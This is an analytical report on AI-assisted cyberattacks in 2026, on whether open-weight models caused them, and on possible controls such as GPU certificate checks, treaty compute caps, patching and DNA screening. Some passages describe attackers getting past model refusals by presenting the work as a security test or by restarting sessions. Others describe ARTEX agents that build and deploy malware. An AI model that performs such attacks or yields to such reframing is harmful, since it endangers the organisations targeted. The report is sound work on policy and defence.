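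Scanners can find some copies of ARTEX because its control panel is often reachable from the internet. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found 1,465 computers with an exposed panel. The FBI put the number at over 1,600 in early November. *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports a later count of 8,427 for June to 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the program on 8 October. Some of these belonged to researchers and professional testers. None of the counts include panels behind a firewall or an ordinary home router, just as Fortra's figures did not include copies of Cobalt Strike that nobody had connected to the internet.

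*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that modified and archived copies kept spreading after the withdrawal.

Security firms have traditionally recognised criminal groups by the programs they reuse. Analysts told Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that hackers now increasingly build new software for each target, which makes the groups harder to recognise. In tests by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model used progress that a different model had made on the same target. An investigator who found traces of both could easily mistake them for the work of one attacker.

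Investigators sometimes learn which model an attacker used because the attacker was careless. In the case Uren describes, the security firm OALABS obtained the hacker's working files, including his CV and his sessions with both models, from a server he had used for his attacks. In November, an ARTEX agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face and tested it on its own machine, where the file stole the agent's data and posted it online. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the stolen data revealed the agent's password, its access key and the model behind it, GPT-5.4. Both hackers were using closed models that ran on the model developers' servers. Someone running a model on a laptop could make the same mistakes, but no company would also have a copy of the conversations.

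The police are in the best position to find a downloaded model once they have a suspect whose laptop they can seize, but the suspect may have encrypted the disk or never saved the conversations. If the model ran on a company's servers instead, the police can also ask the company for its records.

### Malicious software that calls a local model

An attacker can also build a model into the attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write some of its code as it ran. The model wrote small programs that searched for files, copied them and encrypted them. Because the model ran locally, OpenAI could not see or refuse the requests.

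PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype built by engineers at New York University. ESET found it on a public malware-scanning site, where the engineers had uploaded it during testing. According to the university, a complete attack took about 23,000 tokens. A gaming card that generates 30 tokens a second could produce that many in about 13 minutes.

The victim might notice a model of this kind running on its computers, since the file is about 13 GB and running it slows down most office machines. The attacker could avoid this by keeping the model elsewhere and having the malware connect to it. The victim's security staff might then see the connection, but they couldn't tell from it whether the model was running on a rented server or a home computer.

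Malware used in real attacks has more often relied on hosted models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, which it tentatively linked to the Russian hacking group APT28. LameHug got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, but it reached the model through Hugging Face's online service. The following month, thieves who had tampered with Nx, a popular programming tool, used AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to look for passwords. Those assistants ran locally but sent their requests to models on company servers.

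### The reports of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers were combining automated tools such as ARTEX with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which a program uses a hosted model. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that their tools were noisy, which helps defenders detect them.

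Three weeks earlier, however, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Victims often take weeks to discover and report a break-in, so the evidence for September may have arrived late. But published accounts of the NCSC's finding don't give the number of incidents, so it is hard to say how large the rise was.

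Japan did publish figures on unauthorised access. Companies there must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 830 reports of unauthorised access from 1 to 16 October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in the first 16 days of October.

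Each report concerns an affected company, and one break-in can affect many companies. *Double Trouble* notes that attacks that spread from a cloud provider to its customers are becoming more common in Japan, and a survey in Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) found the same for outsourced services such as email distribution. The FBI describes an ARTEX attack on users of one backup service that gave attackers a way into more than 2,250 other organisations. If 500 of Japan's 830 reports had come from ten such break-ins, there would have been only 340 separate attacks. The Japanese total also excludes financial and telecommunications firms, which could make it too low.

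The published figures don't include the attackers' methods. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought to" involve AI.

On 5 December the FBI issued a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. To help defenders recognise the attacks, the FBI lists more than 100 internet addresses and describes typical behaviour, such as bursts of requests and very quick corrections after a failed attempt. Either a hosted or a local model could produce that behaviour. The addresses are weak evidence of where the model was running, because attackers often work through rented or hijacked machines. ThreatRoundup points out that the FBI named no victims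 and gave no number of incidents.

### Whether open weights caused the rise

None of these reports separates models on laptops from hosted ones. The best evidence is the FBI's November alert, which covers ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. Chinese models were the most common there, and DeepSeek's Flash models were used far more than any others. The FBI attributes this to their ability, low cost and lack of noticeable safeguards when the attacker presents the work as a security test.

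Even at four bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Flash is too large for a laptop, so most attackers who used it were probably paying a company to run it. If that company was DeepSeek, they were using the model as they would a closed one and didn't need the published weights, though competition from other companies hosting those weights may have kept the price down.

Johnson reports similar evidence from CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks dozens of groups using AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui said that the safeguards on older DeepSeek models are easy to overcome, and that attackers can start a new session if the model refuses. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes, with very little instruction. This shows that attackers use open-weight models successfully, though they might have succeeded without them.

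Closed models could have caused a similar rise. Sperisen and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, gave people up to eight hours to solve hacking exercises with chatbots from August 2025. The participants almost never solved the harder ones. In 2026 the researchers gave the exercises to two publicly available Claude models, which solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The exercises had no active defenders, so the results may exaggerate how easily a novice could attack a real company. Even so, they make it hard to argue that the autumn attacks required open weights.

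The timing doesn't settle the question either. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, just before the rise that the NCSC describes, but ARTEX had come out in July and attackers were using it by August. Software makers were also fixing far more flaws than usual, and attackers can learn from each fix where unrepaired systems are weak. Any of these could have contributed to the rise, and probably more than one did.

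Uren thinks the hacker in the OALABS case, who used two hosted models, could now do the same with a Qwen 3.6 model on his own computer. That is plausible for old flaws in poorly maintained systems, which don't require a difficult exploit. But Uren cites no test of the smaller model on those targets.

### What incident reports would have to record

To separate these explanations, an agency that collects incident reports would need to record at least:

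- how investigators know that AI was involved, for example from recovered prompts, a provider's records or only the speed of the attack;
- the model and version, and whether someone had removed its safeguards;
- where the model ran: on its developer's servers, another company's servers, a machine the attacker rented, the attacker's own computer, or unknown;
- which steps the model carried out and how much a person helped;
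- when the break-in happened, as well as when the victim discovered it;
- a common case number for all the organisations affected by one break-in.

The agency would need the same information for attacks in which investigators found no AI. Otherwise a rise in AI attacks might only mean that investigators had started looking for them. Knowing what each group used before would also help. If attackers moved from a closed model to an open-weight one and broke into no more companies than before, the open weights probably saved them money without adding much to the harm. A rise in attacks by people who had never managed one before would be stronger evidence that a release had increased the harm.

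Victims could fill in only part of an incident report because they rarely know which model the attacker used. Most of the detail would have to come from providers and the police, which would bias the results towards hosted models. Suppose attackers use hosted models in 60 cases and laptop models in 40. Investigators identify the model in half of the hosted cases, because providers have records, but in only a tenth of the laptop cases. They would report 30 hosted cases and four laptop cases, so laptops would appear to account for 12% of the attacks in which the model was identified, when their true share of all attacks was 40%. An agency could reduce the error by publishing the number of unknown cases and thoroughly investigating a random sample of them, but some attackers would still leave nothing that identified the model.

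## Proposals for limits once the weights are public

Nobody can watch a model running offline on a private laptop, so a limit that survives publication has to work without monitoring. Some proposals would build computers that block the model from running. Others would use a treaty to stop developers from training more dangerous models. A third group consists of defenses meant to make attacks fail even as models spread. By December 2026, only these defenses had moved much beyond proposals, and many of them take longer to put in place than the few months open-weight models need to catch up with closed ones.

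### A graphics card that checks the model

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, posted on an online forum in 2026, proposes that graphics processors (GPUs) refuse to load any model without a safety certificate. It compares this certificate to the ones browsers use to check that a website encrypts its traffic.

A testing body would approve a model, compute a hash of the file and sign the hash with a secret key. When someone tried to run the model, the driver (the software through which programs use a graphics card) would compute the hash again and refuse to load the file if the two hashes differed. Nobody could forge a signature without the key.

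Such a check would keep working after the download, even without an internet connection. It could block a good deal of casual misuse even if some people got around it, because most people never tamper with their drivers.

A graphics driver can't easily detect that it is loading a model, because a file of weights looks much like the data for a video game or a weather simulation. A user could also disguise the file and pass it to the card in pieces. To prevent this, the driver would have to block every unapproved program, including ordinary games and scientific software, or detect a language model from the arithmetic it performs.

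According to the proposal itself, there is also no known way to determine reliably whether a model is safe. One option it describes is to certify only the version that the developer published, which would block copies retrained to remove their refusals. But quantizing a model to run on a laptop changes its hash, so every quantized copy would need its own certificate, as would every hobbyist's harmless modification. To spare hobbyists, the rule would apply only to dangerously powerful models. The driver would then have to estimate how powerful an uncertified model was, and size may not distinguish a small model past a red line from a harmless one.

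One reply to the post recommends building the check into the chip, where it is harder to remove. Apple's phones already refuse software that Apple hasn't signed, and the reply notes that nobody has published a way around this for a recent iPhone with current software. Nvidia has put related technology into some of its GPUs, but outsiders have tested it much less. The iPhone shows that a locked device is technically possible, but it was locked from the start, and its owners accept that Apple approves their programs. People buy desktop computers partly because they can run whatever they want.

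### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what people do with gaming cards. In early 2021, gamers were competing for cards with people who "mined" the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which means earning it by doing large amounts of repetitive calculation. In February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The company offered miners a separate line of products.

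The limit on the RTX 3060's mining speed lasted less than three weeks before Nvidia accidentally published a driver that left it out. From May 2021, the company sold most of its new gaming cards with a revised limit. Miners had recovered about 70% of the full mining speed by August, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia later dropped the limit.

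Nvidia's revised mining limit held partially for about a year, under favourable conditions. Nvidia wanted it to work, had to detect only one well-known calculation, and only needed to make mining less profitable. A limit on dangerous models would have to detect many different programs, and slowing them down would achieve little, since an attacker can leave a model running overnight. A criminal could also do harm with one unlocked card, while miners had to beat the limit on every card to make money.

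Older Nvidia cards had no mining limit, and Nvidia's competitor AMD said it would not restrict mining on its products. The episode also showed the importance of keeping keys secret. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in early 2022 demanded that it remove the limit, and they leaked certificates that criminals then used to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. Someone who stole the signing key for AI models could approve any model.

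### Why most chip proposals leave out home computers

Most proposals for controls on AI chips concern data centres because their proponents want to govern the training of the largest models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case for such controls, recommends excluding small-scale computing to protect privacy and avoid needless burdens.

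The hardware mechanisms suit large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 of them, including a meter inside the chip that counts operations and stops when a licence runs out. One design would add 10,000 security circuits to a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Their combined total would be equal to about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, so space is not an obstacle.

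A meter is no use against someone who only runs a small model, however. Generating a million tokens with a 28-billion-parameter model takes about

2 × (28 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

This is less than a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which European law presumes systemic risk. A meter set for large training runs would not detect it, and one set much lower would also block video games.

On-chip metering would also take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely. If chip makers had begun in December 2026, they would have finished between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The computers people already own would still work, and better small models would make them more capable every year. A government could offer to buy back old cards, but the people it worried about most would have the least reason to sell.

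Buyers could also choose other chips. Many people run models on Apple laptops, which don't use Nvidia's drivers, and a small model can run slowly on an ordinary processor with no graphics card. A rule would have to cover every maker of such chips, including future Chinese makers.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) prefers controls in hardware to limits on who may have the weights. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards foreign providers and informal copies, where oversight is weaker. Countries without large data centres would suffer most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs, so for much of the world, downloading a model is the most practical way to use AI that a foreign company doesn't run.

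This argument also counts against a certificate check, although Gomes doesn't apply it that way. If American companies made the chips and an American body issued the certificates, a hospital in Brazil would need foreign approval to run a model on its own computer. Whoever controlled the list could also refuse models for political or commercial reasons. Gomes names civil liberties and old hardware among the problems any such scheme would have to solve.

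How much privacy owners lose depends on the design. A driver can check a signature without reporting anything. But if testers certified a model and later discovered that it was dangerous, the driver would need an updated list of withdrawn certificates. A computer that stayed offline would never receive the list, and one that had to connect regularly could reveal which models its owner used.

### Treaty caps on training

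A treaty could restrict training before anyone has weights to publish. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments jointly stop training runs above a set size. Chips would have built-in limits on operations and need renewable licences, an international registry would track chip ownership, and governments would restrict chip production and exports. The paper mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible starting point for scrutiny.

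Al Ramiah and colleagues mainly want to prevent AI that people can't control, but a cap could also help limit the models that run on laptops. If nobody trained a more capable large model, developers of small models would have nothing better to distil. Inspectors would also check a limited number of data centres instead of hundreds of millions of laptops.

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that better training methods would soon make any fixed compute cap outdated. They propose that experts lower the cap whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before.

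Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues reported for image recognition. A treaty that starts with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to keep the same ability out of reach must lower the cap to

10²⁵ × 2^(−t/9)

after t months. The table also shows how many H100 chips could reach the cap in a 90-day run, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each.

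| Years after the treaty starts | Cap in FLOP | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 3 | 6 × 10²³ | 200 |
| 6 | 4 × 10²² | 13 |
| 9 | 2 × 10²¹ | 1 |

The rate for language models may differ, and no trend of this kind is certain to last nine years, but a slower rate only delays the problem. Inspectors would at first be looking for something the size of a data centre, and after six years for 13 chips, which together draw about as much power as a home electric car charger.

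Inspectors' current tools are much better at finding data centres. According to Ansari, electricity records and infrared images can reveal a large facility but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide what they were running. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters and mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least developed.

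Ansari would accept hardware that reveals tampering, even if a determined state could still tamper with it. Nuclear inspectors' seals meet a similar standard. This standard suits a few thousand declared machines that inspectors visit, but a seal on a gaming card is useless if nobody inspects it.

The alternative to continually lowering the cap is to slow research that makes training more efficient. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, included both in a draft agreement in November 2025. The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and prohibit research that advances towards superhuman AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. The cap would cover the 28-billion-parameter laptop model, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A cluster of 16 H100s would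 need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so leaving clusters of that size or smaller unmonitored is reasonable as long as training methods don't improve much.

Restricting research would make chips easier to police but people harder to police, because a better training method can fit in a short paper and researchers can often test it on a few machines. Inspectors would have to look at unpublished work, interview employees and decide which improvements to forbid. A forbidden improvement might also cut a hospital's electricity bill or let a university train a harmless model. In the United States, a ban on publishing such work would raise a stronger free-speech objection than a ban on publishing weights, because people read papers and learn from them.

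A treaty would also not affect weights that people already have, and retraining a small model uses far less compute than any of these caps allow. The case for a treaty is therefore strongest for abilities that no public model has yet, and weakest for hacking, because GLM-5.3 can already build working exploits.

### Repairing software before the models spread

If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, society can use the capability lag to prepare for them, which researchers call societal adaptation. For cyberattacks, this means giving defenders the most capable models first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable models.

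*The Defender's Window* (August 2026), by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explains the company's version of this plan. OpenAI had been giving only trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities. Brockman advises organisations to give their security staff an AI agent immediately, starting with internet-facing systems. He says the agent should also work through old reports of flaws, review new code and help write fixes.

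Brockman gives his own website as an example. A publicly available model took about 15 minutes to find 13 problems, including settings that would have let someone forge e-mail in his name, and about an hour to fix them. In the longer term, he expects models to write much safer code and to prove mathematically that important programs are free of certain kinds of flaws. If so, defenders' gains would be permanent, while each attack works only until someone repairs the flaw.

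More than 150 organisations supported OpenAI's open letter that month, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It asks governments to pay for help at hospitals, water companies and local authorities, which seldom have enough security staff. The following week, OpenAI announced a programme for such organisations in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. OpenAI sells the tools it recommends, though Brockman also tells readers to consider competitors' products.

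A personal website is an easy case because its owner can change it at any time and hardly anyone suffers if it breaks. Large organisations are much slower. CyberScoop reports on a study by the telecommunications company Verizon of how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that the US government knew attackers were using. In 2025 they fully repaired only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Since most of the flaws were not fully repaired, the 43-day median presumably covers only completed repairs.

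These were the most urgent flaws, and the organisations already knew about them. Abbasi (2026) writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders are working harder but still falling further behind. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells software for managing repairs to such flaws, but it also supplied more than a billion records for the analysis.

AI could make this worse by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, cites Verizon's latest report, in which the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. Backlogs of reports had also forced some programmes that reward people for finding flaws to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Brockman says OpenAI doesn't want to produce more findings that people have to check, and his plan depends on agents doing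 the repairs too.

The main uncertainty is whether organisations can patch their systems in time. An AI agent can write a patch quickly, but a hospital still has to test it and find a time to restart its machines. Some equipment gets no patches because its maker has closed or stopped supporting it. In its letter, OpenAI concedes that organisations can't always patch a system without interrupting essential services, and recommends other protections in those cases. A hospital might put an old scanner on a separate network so that an intruder who gets into the office computers can't reach it. This takes less time than replacing the scanner, and it also works against flaws nobody has found yet.

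### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biological attacker needs physical materials, usually including synthetic DNA. Laboratories commonly order this DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence. To screen an order, the company compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is before shipping it.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared more than 200 places where someone could interrupt a biological attack and judged synthetic DNA the most promising (*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, 2026). Almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it reveals much more about the customer's purpose than the purchase of a pipette does. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

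Many of these companies have screened orders voluntarily for years, but not all do. IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to its shared office without any questions. Its model of an attacker's choices suggests that screening by 10% or 20% of suppliers is almost useless, because the attacker goes elsewhere. The benefit rises quickly once more than half screen, and IFP's target is 80%. Even at that level, screening works only if attackers don't know which suppliers don't screen.

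On 5 November 2026, the American government issued a policy on buying synthetic DNA, described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Anyone with federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

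It also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised. This is much like the proposed check on graphics cards, but it is more likely to work because a synthesizer does one thing, relatively few people own one, and software can compare a DNA sequence with a list of dangerous ones. Nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights in the same way. Current machines are also less of a threat. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* puts their limit at sequences of under 120 base pairs, too short to replace a commercial supplier.

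The largest gap is that privately funded buyers aren't covered. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Someone working alone at home wouldn't have federal funding either. Suppliers may decide to screen all customers, but no rule requires it. Buyers will also presumably need to know which suppliers have certificates, and IFP warns that attackers could use a public list of companies that screen to learn which ones to avoid.

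*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang 王, 2026) reports other problems that biosecurity experts raised with the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that someone could order a sequence from several suppliers in fragments too short for the policy to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy leaves out synthesizers already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require them to. Researchers can also alter existing DNA without ordering a whole sequence. NIST has to do most of the checking of suppliers and software, and the government has not given it enough money.

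Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private customers. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the House bill, introduced on 31 August, is still in committee. Both bills will lapse if the session ends without a vote. Other countries have done less. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes Britain's guidance as voluntary and New Zealand's bill as stalled. A European proposal would require all suppliers to screen, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins don't expect it to be adopted before 2027. China has no national requirement, although some of its largest suppliers have joined the industry's voluntary scheme. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but countries don't have to adopt it, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

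Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could cover about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. They also warn that AI tools may design dangerous sequences that don't resemble any on a list. IFP considers this less urgent for now, because attackers don't need to disguise a sequence while some suppliers don't screen orders at all.

### What defenders could finish in four months or twelve

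Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today and its developer immediately gives defenders access to it. An open-weight model matches that ability after either four months (about 120 days) or twelve months. The table compares those deadlines with published times for several defensive steps.

| Step | Time needed | Finished in four months? | Finished in twelve months? |
|---|---|---|---|
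| Install an existing repair | Median of 43 days | Usually, where anyone attempts it | Nearly always, where anyone attempts it |
| Find a new flaw, write the repair and install it | About 147 days | Only if the software maker is quick | Yes, in a typical case |
| Put the new American DNA policy into full effect | 340 days from publication | No | Just |
| Require all American suppliers to screen | Time to pass a law, plus up to a year for the rules | No | Very unlikely |
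| Develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide | Years | No | No |

The 147 days allow two weeks for defenders to find the flaw, 90 days for the software maker to repair it and 43 days for a typical user to install the repair. The 90 days match the time Google's security researchers usually give a software maker before they publish a flaw. If the maker needed only 30 days, the total would fall to 87 days, which fits within four months.

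Writing the repair faster therefore matters a great deal when the lag is four months. With twelve months, an organisation could also separate old equipment from the rest of its network and replace some of it. Neither period helps with flaws that nobody repairs, which are the majority in Verizon's figures. Half of the completed repairs took more than 43 days.

The US government took longer to publish its revised DNA screening policy than it now allows for carrying it out. President Trump ordered the revision in May 2025 and gave officials 90 days. They published it 15 months after that deadline, and it will take full effect about 29 months after the order. A government that waits for a dangerous open-weight model before starting on such rules will finish long after people have downloaded the model. Vaccines take even longer. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for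 adequate supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though that rollout was the fastest in history.

Based on model sizes, hacking ability may take an estimated 20 to 23 months to get from a closed model to one that runs on a laptop or gaming card. That would give defenders somewhat more time, enough for most of the software repairs in the table and possibly for a new screening law. But attackers who rent a server can use the larger open-weight model well before then, so a hospital can't safely plan its repairs around the later date.
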